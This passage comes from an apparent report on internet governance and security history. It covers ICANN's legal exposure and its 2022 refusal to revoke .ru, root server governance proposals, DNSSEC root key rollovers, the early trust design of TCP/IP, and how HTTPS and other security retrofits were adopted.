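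ICANN is still a California non-profit, and officials and courts in the United States have legal authority over it. In 2020 a private equity firm, Ethos Capital, tried to buy the company that runs .org. California's attorney general, who supervises the state's charities, sent ICANN a letter urging it to block the sale, and about two weeks later it did. The letter may not have been decisive, because ICANN's board had its own doubts about the deal, but a letter from an official elsewhere would not have carried the same weight.

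The courts have been more cautious. Victims of terrorism who had won judgments against Iran, Syria and North Korea asked American courts to let them seize those countries' domains. In August 2016 a federal appeals court refused, largely because seizure would harm everyone else who used names in them, but it did not rule that such domains were beyond its reach. US sanctions also apply to ICANN, which may need a government licence to deal with people in sanctioned countries. All this makes up much of what Komaitis calls America's structural leverage.

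The best test of ICANN's neutrality came on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke .ru, .su and Russia's Cyrillic domain, and to shut down the root servers in Russia. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused within days, replying that ICANN had no power to impose sanctions and that its job was to keep the internet working rather than to stop it.

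The refusal was a decision as well as a limit on ICANN's powers. Since 2016 no government has stood between ICANN and Verisign in the approval chain, so in principle PTI could have sent Verisign a request to delete .ru. That would have broken ICANN's rules on country domains and probably destroyed other countries' trust in the file. Froomkin had argued in 2000 that Commerce could use such a power only once, and the same applies to ICANN. (ICANN is itself one of the 12 root server operators, so it could have shut down its own machines in Russia, but it had no control over those of the other operators.)

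ICANN passed this test, but the test could have been harder. The request came from a foreign government, and the US government did not back it with an order. Instead, in April 2022 the US Treasury issued a general licence that exempted much internet communication from its Russian sanctions. Nobody knows what ICANN would do if an American court or president ordered it to remove a country's domain.

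### Root server operators whom nobody can remove

When the end of the American role led people to ask who held ICANN to account, the committee of root server operators began to ask the same about its own members, according to ICANN's *The Root Server System Governance Structure* (2026). The 12 operators still worked roughly as Jon Postel had arranged with them, without contracts or payment. Peter Koch of DENIC, the registry for Germany's .de domain, told a meeting in June 2026 that there was no procedure for removing an operator, adding one, or choosing between candidates (transcript, ICANN 2026).

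The operators' committee proposed a governance model in 2018. A working group then spent years on it and approved a final version by consensus on 18 February 2026. The group held 59 teleconferences and four workshops since 2022 alone (Verd, 2026, *Root Server System Governance Working Group (GWG) Deliverables*). It left the rules for adding or removing operators to be written by a council it designed.

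The council would have 24 votes. Each of the 12 operators would have one, and the registries of generic domains and those of country domains would have six each. Koch said the group could find no solution without a seat for every operator. If a third outside group joined, the three would share the other 12 seats. If the council decided by simple majority, it would need 13 votes, so the registries could not remove an operator unless at least one operator voted with them.

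Companies that run resolvers would have no vote, although they depend on the root servers as directly as anyone. Koch explained that the group had looked for an organisation to represent them and had not found one. The omission is odd, because only resolver operators can stop using a root server by taking it off their lists.

Huston, who attended the group as a liaison from the IETF, thought it could only restate the status quo because every operator had a place in it. He complained that the draft hardly dealt with money or the council's relationship to ICANN. Netnod (2025), which operates the root server in Stockholm, shared part of his concern and asked the group to settle the new body's legal form and jurisdiction instead of deferring them. In September 2025, the Internet Architecture Board (IAB, 2025) asked for more detail on accountability.

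By October 2026 the IAB's tone had hardened. It wrote to ICANN's board that the model could not hold operators to account, yet would offer them funding and in effect guarantee their survival. Domain Brief's *Das IAB stellt sich gegen das geplante Aufsichtsmodell für die Root-Server*, an article in a German newsletter on domains, summarises six changes that the IAB wants before anyone sets up the council:

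- Seats for more groups, such as internet users, governments, the address registries and the internet's engineers.
- Equal voting weight for the operators, the domain registries and the other groups.
- No double votes for an organisation with two roles, such as Verisign, which runs root servers and .com.
- An independent panel to hear appeals when the council appoints, suspends or removes an operator.
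- Oversight of the council like the community's oversight of ICANN's board.
- A binding funding arrangement from the start.

The second demand matters most. If the 24 votes were split into equal thirds, the operators would have eight, and the other two groups could outvote them with 16. But the operators could still refuse to take part, because they own their machines and have no contract that anyone could enforce. That is presumably why the working group gave them half the votes.

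ICANN's board makes the decision. Its chair thanked the group in February but did not commit the board to anything. CircleID's *ICANN Board to Review New gTLD Round Milestones, Root Server Governance* reported on 13 October that directors would look at timelines and safeguards at a workshop that month, but gave no sign of a vote. The board was still considering the model when ICANN published the IAB's letter on 21 October.

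Huston favours a different approach that would make the operators matter less. The root zone is small, so every resolver could keep a full copy and stop querying the root servers. Some already do, including Google's public resolver. The zone file now contains a signed digest, a short value computed from all its contents, so a resolver can fetch a copy from anywhere and check that nobody has altered it. If most resolvers did this, the operators would in practice lose power without any council voting on it, but resolvers would depend even more on the key used to sign the digest.

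### Replacing the root key

DNSSEC, the Domain Name System Security Extensions, adds digital signatures to DNS answers. A resolver that checks them starts from a trust anchor, a public key that it accepts without further proof and uses to check other keys. The trust anchor for the root is the public half of the root's key-signing key (KSK). Suppose such a resolver looks up www.potaroo.net, and all the domains involved are signed.

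1. The resolver fetches the root zone's list of public keys and checks that the KSK signed the list. One of the keys on it is a zone-signing key, which Verisign uses to sign the contents of the root zone.
2. With the zone-signing key, the resolver checks the root's signed record for .net, which holds a fingerprint of .net's own key.
3. It fetches .net's keys, matches them against the fingerprint, and uses them to check a similar fingerprint for potaroo.net.
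4. It fetches potaroo.net's keys and uses them to check the signature on the IP address.

A resolver with an outdated KSK fails at step 1, and nearly every later lookup fails too. Most domains are unsigned and many resolvers do not check signatures, but the resolvers that do serve a large number of people. ICANN keeps the private half of the KSK in secure hardware at two sites, both in the United States. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, staff and community volunteers usually meet four times a year to use it. At each meeting they sign the zone-signing keys for a three-month period.

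Replacing the KSK is harder than the 2016 handover in one respect, because every resolver that checks signatures has to learn the new key. But engineers had worked out a method, set out in the standard RFC 5011, before the root was signed in 2010. ICANN adds the new key to the root's key list and signs the list with the old key, which resolvers already trust. A resolver that sees the new key waits 30 days, or longer if the list has a longer storage time, and trusts the key only if it is still listed. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) quotes the rule, which also ensures that the resolver has seen at least two valid lists containing the new key.

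The wait protects against theft. Without it, a thief with the old private key could sign a list containing a key of their own, and resolvers would trust that key at once. The wait gives the real owner a month to notice and revoke the stolen key. But it also means that a resolver can miss the change if it is switched off that month or cannot save the new key to its disk. Other resolvers do not follow RFC 5011 and depend on software updates, in which vendors often supply the current key, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*.

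ICANN intended to replace the first key after about five years. It generated the replacement in 2016, published it in July 2017 and planned to switch to it on 11 October 2017. Two weeks before that date, ICANN postponed the switch because some resolvers, using a new feature that let them report which keys they trusted, were reporting only the old one. The presentation by NOG.fi, the Finnish network operators' group, attributes the delay to "noisy metrics", since nobody could tell how many users relied on those resolvers. ICANN used the extra year to check that resolvers had the new key, according to *DNSSEC root KSK rollover restarted* by SIDN, the registry for the Dutch .nl domain.

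ICANN made the switch on 11 October 2018. It heard of outages at only two internet providers around that time and could not establish the cause of either. In hindsight, the postponement was probably too cautious, but ICANN could not have known this in 2017, and a wrong guess would have cut off people who had never heard of DNSSEC.

The pandemic disrupted the second replacement, which should have been routine, because the volunteers could not travel to the ceremonies in 2020 and 2021. ICANN generated a new key in 2023 but abandoned it because the hardware that held it was reaching the end of its life. It generated another, KSK-2024, in April 2024 and added it to the root zone on 11 January 2025. Resolvers that followed the rule began to trust it on 10 February. ICANN then waited another 20 months. In July 2026 it stated that more than 95 percent of the resolvers that report their keys had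 adopted the new one, a figure that excludes resolvers that do not report.

On Sunday 11 October 2026 the new key began signing the root's key list. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found only small failures in the first days, when some resolvers could still use stored copies of the old list. An administrator reported that mail servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older could not look up signed domains, so messages got stuck. The owner of an ASUS router found that its firmware contained only the old key. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, reports that ICANN declared the change complete on 15 October and said it was looking into reports of affected systems.

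ICANN can replace the most widely trusted key in the DNS with little damage, though not on time. The first two keys each signed the root for about eight years instead of the planned five. Neither replacement changed who holds the private key, which must have made both easier to agree on. Nobody stood to lose control, so the delays came from engineering and travel.

ICANN will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and plans to generate the next one that April. That key will change the signature method from RSA to ECDSA, which is newer and produces shorter signatures. ICANN intends to retire KSK-2024 in 2029, after about three years of use.

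## How the internet's basic protocols came to trust every machine

The root zone gives a few organisations power because nearly every resolver relies on that one file. TCP/IP has no such file, and machines can send packets without anyone's approval. The main governance choice in its design was to trust the information each machine and network provides about itself.

### What TCP, IP and BGP take on trust

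IP moves single packets. Routers, the machines that join networks together, read each packet's destination address and pass the packet along until it arrives or gets lost. TCP runs only on the two computers at the ends. It numbers the data, confirms what has arrived and resends what has not, so that a file comes out complete and in order. The two began as one protocol, but the designers split them because a missing packet disrupts live speech less than a late one, as Clark (1988) explains in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*.

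Routers don't need the source address to deliver a packet, so IP doesn't require them to check it. The sender can put a false address there and the packet can still arrive, like a letter with a false return address.

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other where to send packets. Each network announces the blocks of addresses it can deliver to, and its neighbours pass the announcement on. BGP itself does not require a network to prove that it holds those addresses. In 1997 an American provider with the network number 7007 mistakenly announced that it had the best routes to most of the internet. Routes elsewhere took more than four hours to settle, even after the provider had powered down its router. The security researcher Steven Bellovin recounts the case in *A Look Back at “Security Problems in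 the TCP/IP Protocol Suite”* (2004), which reprints his 1989 paper with new comments. By 2004 spammers were deliberately claiming other people's addresses, sending their mail and withdrawing the claim before anyone noticed.

Checking that an announcement came from a neighbour doesn't solve this, because the neighbour may be passing on a false announcement it received from elsewhere. Large providers can compare the announcements of small customer networks with a list of the addresses those customers hold. Bellovin thought little filtering was possible between two large providers, since each passes on routes for many other networks.

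### What the designers put first

David Clark was the internet's chief protocol architect for most of the 1980s. His 1988 paper gives the main goal as connecting existing networks, and then lists seven further goals in order of importance:

1. Communication continues when networks or routers fail.
2. The internet supports several types of service.
3. It works over many kinds of network.
4. Different organisations can manage their own parts.
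5. It is cost-effective.
6. Attaching a computer takes little effort.
7. The resources people use can be accounted for.

Clark warned that putting the goals in a different order would have produced an entirely different network. He explained that an army at war cares more about keeping its network running than about who used how much of it, whereas a commercial network would reverse those priorities. He used "accountability" to mean keeping track of that use. No goal on the list covers identifying or stopping a machine that misbehaves, and the word "security" doesn't appear. When Clark added comments to the paper in 2013, he found the omission "somewhat odd". The list he had drawn up around 2008 for a future internet began with security.

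The ranking is one participant's account, written about 15 years after the work began, but the design fits it well. So that conversations between computers would survive failures, the designers kept all information about each conversation in the two computers having it, and none in the routers between them. If a router crashes during a file transfer, the packets take another route and the transfer continues. As a result of this choice, routers don't know which conversations exist, so they can't tell a genuine packet from a forged one. Clark later commented that the design has to trust the computers at the ends and has few ways to discipline them. He wrote that in 1988 the designers could see the problem coming but "had no view as to how to think about it".

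### Encryption in the 1970s

The usual explanation for this trust, that everyone on the ARPANET knew everyone else, is partly true. David Walden, who worked on the network's packet switches at the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), says in Xconomy's *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* (2019) that a site would have fired anyone who misbehaved. But people raised the subject of security early and repeatedly.

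In 1964 Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, proposed a national network that would encrypt every message from sender to recipient. According to Keyed In's *Edges and Ends* (2022), a newsletter on the history of computer security, the civilian researchers who built the ARPANET left encryption out because it added complexity and they didn't need it. In January 1972 a meeting of computer scientists at the University of Colorado debated whether the network should identify callers, much like caller ID. Peter Denning, who wanted this for his own computers, recalls that most people there opposed it because they thought users had a right to be anonymous.

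Also in 1972, Larry Roberts, who ran the ARPANET programme, asked the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's codemaking and eavesdropping agency, for help with security. According to Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, the NSA's research deputy wanted to do only classified research, which Roberts's office did not want to fund. Diffie tells the story in Freshfields' *Turing with Vint and Whit*, a 2023 conversation with the TCP/IP designer Vint Cerf.

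The military got its encryption anyway, through a device that sat between a computer and the network and encrypted whatever passed through. In an interview with Xconomy, the historian Bradley Fidler dates the design work to 1973 and a working system to 1976. BBN's quarterly report for November 1976, *Private line interface development. Packet network security*, covers the device. As Yost notes in *Computer Security, Part 2*, summarising research by Fidler and Quinn DuPont, this set a pattern of encrypting data at the edge of a network and leaving the middle unchanged.

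Cerf began working with the NSA on encrypting packets around 1975. Packets can arrive out of order, so each needed a marker showing where it belonged in the stream of key material. His team solved that problem, but distributing the keys was, in his words, "a nightmare", because somebody had to physically deliver them to every party.

He has given several reasons for leaving encryption out of TCP/IP. In Scientific American's *The creation of the Internet, privacy, and a geek joke* (2013), he says that encryption equipment was classified and that no practical public-key system was available when he and his colleagues standardised the design in 1978. Ten years later, talking to Diffie, he added that graduate students, who get distracted by exams, would have had to manage the keys. He thought it better to wait because, clearly, "we could retrofit that into the architecture".

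The argument from timing is the weakest of these. RSA, a practical public-key system, became public in 1977, four years before the final specifications of TCP and IP came out in September 1981. Still, RSA was slow on the computers of the day, and the military system depended on one authority that distributed keys and decided who got them. Researchers at dozens of universities had no such authority. Creating one would have put a control point in the middle of the network, where the holder of the keys could have decided who joined. Diffie calls it "incredibly lucky" that the designers couldn't build a secure network, because one that could keep people out would have kept out start-ups.

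So leaving out encryption was largely a decision to postpone it. The people involved seem to have thought much less about hostile members of the network. In *“Father of the Internet” wasn’t thinking about attacks*, an undated post by the email security company Cloudmark, Cerf says he didn't think about anyone attacking TCP while he was working on it. This fits with his NSA work if that work dealt with eavesdroppers, whom encryption would stop, and not with connected machines sending false information.

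### A forged connection, step by step

Bellovin's 1989 paper described what a machine could do by forging its source address. Many universities ran a version of Unix from the University of California, Berkeley. It let administrators name trusted machines, whose users could run commands on the server without a password. The server recognised a trusted machine only by its source address.

Forging a packet's source address was easy, but TCP happened to make it harder to open a connection from a forged address. To open a connection, the client sends a starting number, the server replies with its own, and the client has to repeat the server's number. The server sends its reply to the address on the first packet, so a forger never sees it. This protection works only if nobody can guess the server's number, but Berkeley's software raised that number by a fixed amount every second and by half that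 amount for each new connection.

1. The attacker opens an ordinary connection to the server and notes its number.
2. From this the attacker works out what the next number will be.
3. The attacker asks for a second connection, with the trusted machine's address as the source.
4. The server sends its reply to the trusted machine, which would normally object. The attacker therefore picks a moment when that machine is down or too busy to respond.
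5. The attacker repeats back the predicted number. The server treats the connection as coming from the trusted machine and runs the commands that follow.

Berkeley's counter was slower than the TCP specification required, but following the specification would not have helped much. A counter that follows it rises about 250,000 times a second. Bellovin assumed that an attacker could estimate a packet's travel time to within 10 milliseconds, which leaves 2,500 possible numbers. At five seconds per attempt, trying them all takes about three and a half hours. If the server chose its 32-bit number at random, the attacker would face more than four billion possibilities.

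Critics objected that Bellovin had blamed TCP/IP for a fault in Berkeley's software, and he later partly agreed. No official standard had approved logging in by network address, and the TCP standard had never guaranteed that its sequence numbers would be hard to guess. But the standards offered no other way to verify who was connecting, and Berkeley's programs had become de facto standards that many vendors copied.

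Bellovin credits R.T. Morris with first describing the attack, in a Bell Labs report of February 1985 (Bellovin, 1995, *More on the new CERT advisory*). Vendors generally did not try to fix the vulnerability until after a well-publicised attack in 1994, according to a 2001 column in Network World. In that attack, Kevin Mitnick, a fugitive hacker, used the method against the security researcher Tsutomu Shimomura.

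### The worm of November 1988

Morris was a student when he wrote that report. In November 1988, as a graduate student at Cornell, he released a program that copied itself from machine to machine across the internet. It exploited bugs in two common programs and guessed weak passwords. Once inside a machine, it also tried to get into machines that this one trusted. It often infected the same computer repeatedly until the computer slowed to a halt.

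Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) write in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, a comparison of internet and AI agent protocols, that the worm disabled over 6,000 computers. That figure comes from a rough guess that the worm had reached a tenth of about 60,000 connected machines. The three authors call the worm a watershed because it showed how weakly personal trust and academic good faith protected a growing network.

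The worm did not forge addresses, and Bellovin left it out of his analysis because it relied on bugs in particular programs. It is therefore better evidence about the trust between machines than about the design of IP. It showed that a single insider could do serious damage, a risk the people at the 1972 meeting had accepted when there were only about two dozen sites.

The response left TCP/IP unchanged. The Defense Department's research agency funded an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate repairs, and a federal court convicted Morris in 1990. Organisations increasingly protected themselves with firewalls, machines at the edge of a network that block unwanted traffic.

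### Who gained and who paid

Openness mainly benefited newcomers. The historian Janet Abbate contrasts the internet with AT&T's telephone monopoly, which fought in the 1940s and 1950s to stop the sale of the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic attachment that let callers speak more privately. On the internet, anyone could connect a new device or start a new service without asking the network's owner.

The internet providers best placed to prevent attacks had little reason to do so. A provider knows which addresses it has given its customers, so it can drop any outgoing packet with a different source address. Bellovin wrote in 2004 that too few providers did this, although it was recommended practice. Each provider had to pay for a filter that protected people on other networks.

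Suppose that 100 networks can each filter at a cost of 2, and each filter spares every other network 0.1 in damage. If all of them filter, each gains 9.9 − 2 = 7.9. But a network that stops filtering saves 2 and still receives the 9.9 from everyone else. This is harder to fix than the choice between two standards, where people were glad to switch once 40 others had, because a network does better without a filter however many others have one.

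### The switch of 1 January 1983

The ARPANET's first protocol for communication between computers, the Network Control Program (NCP), assumed a single uniform network. The Defense Department wanted to add radio and satellite networks, which NCP could not handle, so it ordered every site to move to TCP/IP. A plan that Jon Postel published in November 1981 let sites run both protocols for a year. Cerf later recalled that the network's managers blocked NCP for one day in mid-1982 and for two days that autumn to show they were serious. On 1 January 1983 they disabled it for good. Some sites had not finished the move and took months to catch up.

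The switch to TCP/IP worked because there were only a few hundred computers and one agency paid for the network. The agency did not have to persuade each site to adopt TCP/IP, since it could make NCP useless to all of them on the same day. The switch was also probably the last easy opportunity to add a check on who was sending. The military, which had the most to fear, instead moved its own computers to a separate network that year because it saw the ARPANET's growth as a security risk.

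The nearest modern equivalent is the replacement of IP, which has run short of addresses. Clark recalls that in the mid-1970s somebody proposed addresses of variable length, which would have allowed for growth. The designers rejected the idea because routers of the time would have struggled to read them quickly enough, and settled on 32 bits, enough for about 4.3 billion addresses. Engineers published a successor with much longer addresses, IPv6, in 1995. A computer with only an old address cannot talk directly to one with only a new address, so networks have had to run both versions or translate between them. Nobody can turn the old version off. In 2025, somewhat under half of Google's users reached Google over IPv6.

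### Did TCP/IP win on quality?

Before TCP/IP spread to the public, governments tried to replace it with an official standard. ISO began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) in 1977 and published its basic model in 1984. The European Community, the national telephone administrations and large manufacturers such as IBM backed OSI. But by 1994 TCP/IP had clearly won, and European governments dropped their policy of buying only OSI.

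OSI suffered because it had to satisfy so many interests. When the delegates could not agree on one protocol for reliable delivery, they adopted five. In 1987 a trade journalist reported that fully testing one of the resulting protocols would take 100 million scenarios. TCP/IP's specifications were free, while ISO charged for each document. According to Bucknall and colleagues, many ISO committees were coordinating their OSI work by email over TCP/IP in the early 1990s.

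But TCP/IP also had a head start, and public money helped it. Berkeley's Unix included it by 1983, and from 1985 the National Science Foundation required universities to use it if they took the foundation's money for an internet connection. In 1989, TCP/IP carried 15 percent of the traffic on multinational companies' networks, while OSI products carried 2 percent.

Maathuis and Smit tried to separate quality from timing by collecting expert judgements from the years when buyers were choosing between TCP/IP and OSI. Most favoured TCP/IP on technical and economic grounds, although reviewers thought OSI's file transfer was better and its security received more attention. They conclude that the case fits Liebowitz and Margolis's view that better products win. They see first-degree path dependence at most, because people could foresee TCP/IP's weak security and accepted it as less important.

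This convincingly answers whether buyers made a mistake, but it does not really separate the two causes. Several of the advantages that Maathuis and Smit credit to TCP/IP, such as timely availability, a proven record and many trained engineers, came from being first. They also quote a 1994 US standards agency report suggesting that the outcome might have been quite different if competitively priced OSI products had been widely available before TCP/IP became entrenched.

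Their verdict on security is also too generous. The users who accepted the risk in the 1980s were mostly researchers, and the banks and shops that came later inherited the decision. Clark's two lists suggest that the designers' priorities changed. That looks more like second-degree path dependence, in which a sensible choice turns out badly later. OSI would not necessarily have been safer, since products with its security features were only starting to appear in 1994.

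### How the network stopped accepting changes

Once TCP/IP had won, its users could in theory still improve it. TCP has space for options, extra fields that two computers can use if both understand them. A computer ignores any option it does not understand, so a new feature should need changes only on the two computers that use it.

By 2000 many paths ran through middleboxes, machines that do more than pass packets on. Some are firewalls, and others rewrite packets so that a whole household or office can share a single address, which the shortage of addresses had made necessary. Middleboxes inspect TCP's fields, and many reject or alter what they do not recognise. The result is ossification, in which a protocol loses its ability to change because deployed equipment rejects anything unfamiliar.

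Michio Honda and colleagues measured this in *Is It Still Possible to Extend TCP?* (2011). Volunteers in 24 countries ran a program on 142 networks, including home connections, mobile networks and public hotspots. The program sent specially made TCP packets to a server that the researchers controlled, so they could compare what left each computer with what arrived. One test opened a connection with a TCP option that no equipment could have been designed to handle.

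| Type of connection | Paths tested | Paths that removed the unknown option |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web traffic | 142 | 20 (14 percent) |
| Encrypted web traffic | 142 | 9 (6 percent) |
| A port number with no standard use | 135 | 6 (4 percent) |

The connection still opened in these tests, so removing the option did no harm if the software could manage without it. Other tests found middleboxes that changed TCP's numbering or acknowledged data on the server's behalf. At least a quarter of the paths interfered with TCP in some way beyond ordinary firewall blocking. The sample was small and depended on who volunteered, so the percentages are rough. Honda and colleagues concluded that people could still extend TCP, but only with designs that detect interference and fall back to the old behaviour. Multipath TCP, which lets a phone use Wi-Fi and a mobile network at once, works this way, and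 Apple adopted it for Siri in 2013.

Later measurements differ on how bad the problem is. Brian Trammell and colleagues (2015) tested Explicit Congestion Notification, a 2001 addition that lets routers warn of congestion without discarding packets. They found that only about five websites in a thousand took longer to connect when a client asked for it. Anna Maria Mandalari and colleagues (2018) tested mobile networks and found that more than half of the carriers erased the warning field at the first router. The packets still arrived, so customers had no reason to complain. Mandalari and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had measured from unrepresentative places.

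The firewalls and address-sharing boxes were mostly sensible purchases by people with a security problem or too few addresses. Together they gave thousands of owners the power to block changes to TCP, though few of them know it. In 1983 the Defense Department's managers could have named every site that had to change, but nobody has a list of the world's middleboxes. Some later protocols, including QUIC, therefore encrypt most of the fields that middleboxes used to read.

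## Adding security to the internet afterwards: which attempts succeeded

Vint Cerf was right that engineers could add encryption to the internet later, but most of the web did not have it until the late 2010s. Other gaps in the original design are still only partly closed. The table lists five retrofits, which are features added to a standard after it is in wide use. All five had published specifications by 2012, but only HTTPS is nearly universal. IPv6 is not mainly a security measure, but it faces the same obstacle because it has to replace the address format on equipment already in use.

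| Retrofit | What it fixes | Who pays | Who benefits | What an early adopter gains alone | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Spying on web pages and altering them | Website owners | Their visitors | Protection for visitors, whose browsers already support it | 95 to 99 percent of page loads in Chrome |
| RPKI (signed records of who may announce which addresses) | Networks announcing other people's addresses | Address holders, and carriers that check | Address holders and those who send them traffic | Nothing until carriers check | 70 percent of routes, October 2026 |
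| DNSSEC | Forged DNS answers | Domain owners and registries | Users whose resolvers check signatures | Little until resolvers check | Under 10 percent of domains |
| Source address filtering | Packets with forged sender addresses | The network that filters | Every other network | Almost nothing | At least a quarter of tested networks did not filter, 2019 |
| IPv6 | The shortage of addresses | Networks, which must run two versions | Networks with too few old addresses | Little, since it still needs the old version | About half of users, October 2026 |

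### Getting past the first adopters

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, modelled why secure protocols stall, using the same kind of network effect as in the example of the 100 users. Each user waits until adopting the protocol would make them better off, so it spreads without help only if users can join in an order that makes each one better off as soon as they join.

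They prefer a benefit curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens. If x is the share of users who have adopted and M is the benefit when everybody has, each adopter gets ln(1 + (e^M − 1)x). Suppose that M is 3 and adopting costs 1. The benefit equals the cost when x is about 0.09. Once 9 percent of users have adopted, the rest will follow on their own, but the first 9 percent would have to join at a loss.

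Protocols that check who sent something are harder to get started. Suppose Bob can verify signed email and receives an unsigned message with Alice's name on it. If Alice signs all her email, the message is a forgery. If she has not adopted signatures, it may be real, and Bob cannot tell which. He loses the benefit of checking if he accepts unsigned messages, but rejecting them cuts him off from everyone who has not adopted signatures. If being cut off adds a loss of up to 2, in proportion to the share of people who have not adopted, the tipping point in the example rises from 9 percent to about 41 percent.

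Ozment and Schechter describe six ways to get past this point. An authority can require everyone to adopt the protocol, or only enough users to reach the tipping point. Designers can bundle it with something people want, or make it useful inside a single organisation. Groups can agree to adopt it together, and somebody can subsidise adoption.

SSH, which lets administrators control distant servers over an encrypted connection, spread one organisation at a time. It replaced the Berkeley remote login programs, whose trust in network addresses Bellovin had criticised, and a company that switched got the full benefit almost immediately. *Why are some protocols hard to deploy?*, a 2013 post to a cryptography mailing list, contrasts DNSSEC with SSH, which an administrator could set up in minutes without anyone else's cooperation.

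### HTTPS: from shops to nearly every page

HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, had no encryption when it appeared in 1991. Netscape, which made the leading browser of the mid-1990s, developed an encrypted layer to run underneath it. The IETF published its own version of that layer, TLS, in 1999 and the specification for HTTPS in 2000.

1. The owner creates a pair of keys and asks a certificate authority, a company or non-profit that issues certificates, to vouch for the public one.
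2. The authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, often by asking for a particular file to appear on the site, and signs a certificate.
3. When a visitor connects, the browser checks that the certificate matches the domain name and leads back to an authority on the browser's list.
4. The browser and the site agree on temporary keys and encrypt everything they exchange.

Certificates expire, so the owner has to repeat the first two steps regularly. In 2006 a certificate cost between $20 and almost $1,000, and the encryption used a lot of computing power. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, which is a mandate for part of the population in Ozment and Schechter's terms. The requirement worked on merchants but did not spread HTTPS to other sites. There were fewer than 300,000 certificates for web servers when .com alone had 40 million names.

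Most of the growth in HTTPS use came after 2014. *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues, 2025) reports that under 30 percent of Firefox page loads used HTTPS that year. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues) found that half of the top websites still used unencrypted HTTP by default in February 2017, although most desktop browsing already ran over HTTPS. In Chrome, the share of page loads over HTTPS rose from 30–45 percent in 2015 to 95–99 percent around 2020, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025).

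### Free certificates, warnings and mandates

Several changes happened at once in these years, and nobody ran an experiment to separate their effects. But they reached different sites at different times, which gives some idea of what each one did.

The largest sites moved to HTTPS first. *You, the Web and Your Device* (2018), a study of browsing in traffic records, shows Google Search and Facebook finishing the move in 2013, followed by Yahoo and LinkedIn in 2014 and Wikipedia in 2015. Google and Facebook alone accounted for around 65 percent of the HTTPS traffic in those records. The operators of these sites could easily afford certificates, and they moved before the free certificate authority Let's Encrypt opened and before browsers began to warn about unencrypted pages. News of government surveillance is a more likely cause than free certificates or browser warnings, and Felt and colleagues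 date the industry's campaign for HTTPS to public reports of spying and tampering.

Government mandates had a strong effect on a small group. In June 2015 the White House budget office ordered federal agencies to move their websites to HTTPS by the end of 2016. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, later reported that 70 percent of federal domains used HTTPS, compared with about 33 percent of the million most popular sites. Federal agencies had the same free certificates and browsers as everybody else, so much of the gap was probably due to the order. But the US government has only about a thousand such domains, and the order cannot explain much of the rise in HTTPS elsewhere.

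Free certificates mattered most for small sites. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, opened to the public in December 2015 with free certificates that software can request and renew automatically. By January 2017 it had more than 20 million active certificates. Mirian, Thompson and colleagues scanned the million most popular sites in August 2017 for *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (2018). HTTPS worked on 60 percent of the top 10,000 and 45 percent of the rest. Let's Encrypt had issued 17 percent of the smaller sites' certificates but only 4 percent of the top sites'. Of the smaller sites that changed authority, 29 percent moved to Let's Encrypt, compared with 8 percent of the top sites that changed.

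Sites had reasons besides price for those changes. They left two authorities, StartCom and WoSign, for Let's Encrypt at especially high rates. Both had offered free certificates, but browser makers had announced in late 2016 that they would stop trusting new certificates from either.

A free certificate was also not enough by itself. Among smaller sites, 81 percent of those on Cloudflare, which turned on HTTPS automatically and free of charge, had a working HTTPS version. The share was 24 percent on GoDaddy, which charged for HTTPS on most of its plans, and 25 percent among sites that ran their own servers, although Let's Encrypt was free for them too. Mirian and colleagues found that HTTPS had almost no relationship with a site's age or with whether Let's Encrypt's installation tool supported its server software. These are correlations, and Cloudflare may attract owners who care about security,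 but they suggest that owners adopted HTTPS mainly when somebody else did the work.

The effect of browser warnings is the hardest to assess. In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began to warn about unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers, and from July 2018 Chrome labelled every HTTP page "Not secure". According to Google's *Say “yes” to HTTPS*, the number of the top 100 sites that used HTTPS by default rose from 37 to 71 in the year to October 2017. Certificate prices cannot explain that rise. The warnings can explain part of it, but Felt and colleagues found that adoption among top sites had already doubled in the year to early 2017, when most of the pressure came from surveillance news, search rankings and public league tables.

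From this evidence, I think large companies' own decisions mattered most in the early growth, and free, automatic certificates mattered most in the spread to small sites, with warnings adding pressure in both cases.

Growth in HTTPS use then levelled off. Kerschbaumer and colleagues measured page loads by over 140 million Firefox users in early 2025 and found that 2.4 percent still went unencrypted to public sites. HTTPS accounted for 98 percent of page loads in Denmark but 51 percent in Sudan. Only about two million people ever switched on Firefox's strict HTTPS-only mode, and a third of them switched it off again.

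Browser makers have therefore changed the defaults. Since October 2026 Chrome has asked every user for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that the "Not secure" label appeared only after the user's data had been exposed, and that many people never noticed it. In Google's trial, the median user saw fewer than one of the new warnings a week. Google could not have done this in 2015, when the warning would have interrupted more than half of all page loads.

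Browsers also solved the problem of knowing which sites support encryption. An attacker on the network can keep a visitor on the unencrypted version of a site if the browser asks for that version first. Ozment and Schechter hoped domains would use DNSSEC to publish a signed statement that they support a secure protocol. Instead, browsers now ship with a list of about 106,000 domains that they must never contact without encryption.

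### Four slower retrofits

RPKI has spread quickly for a measure that doesn't benefit its first adopters. On 24 February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a route for its addresses, but the route spread and cut off the site in much of the world. With RPKI, YouTube can sign a record that names the network allowed to announce its addresses, and other networks can then reject announcements from anyone else.

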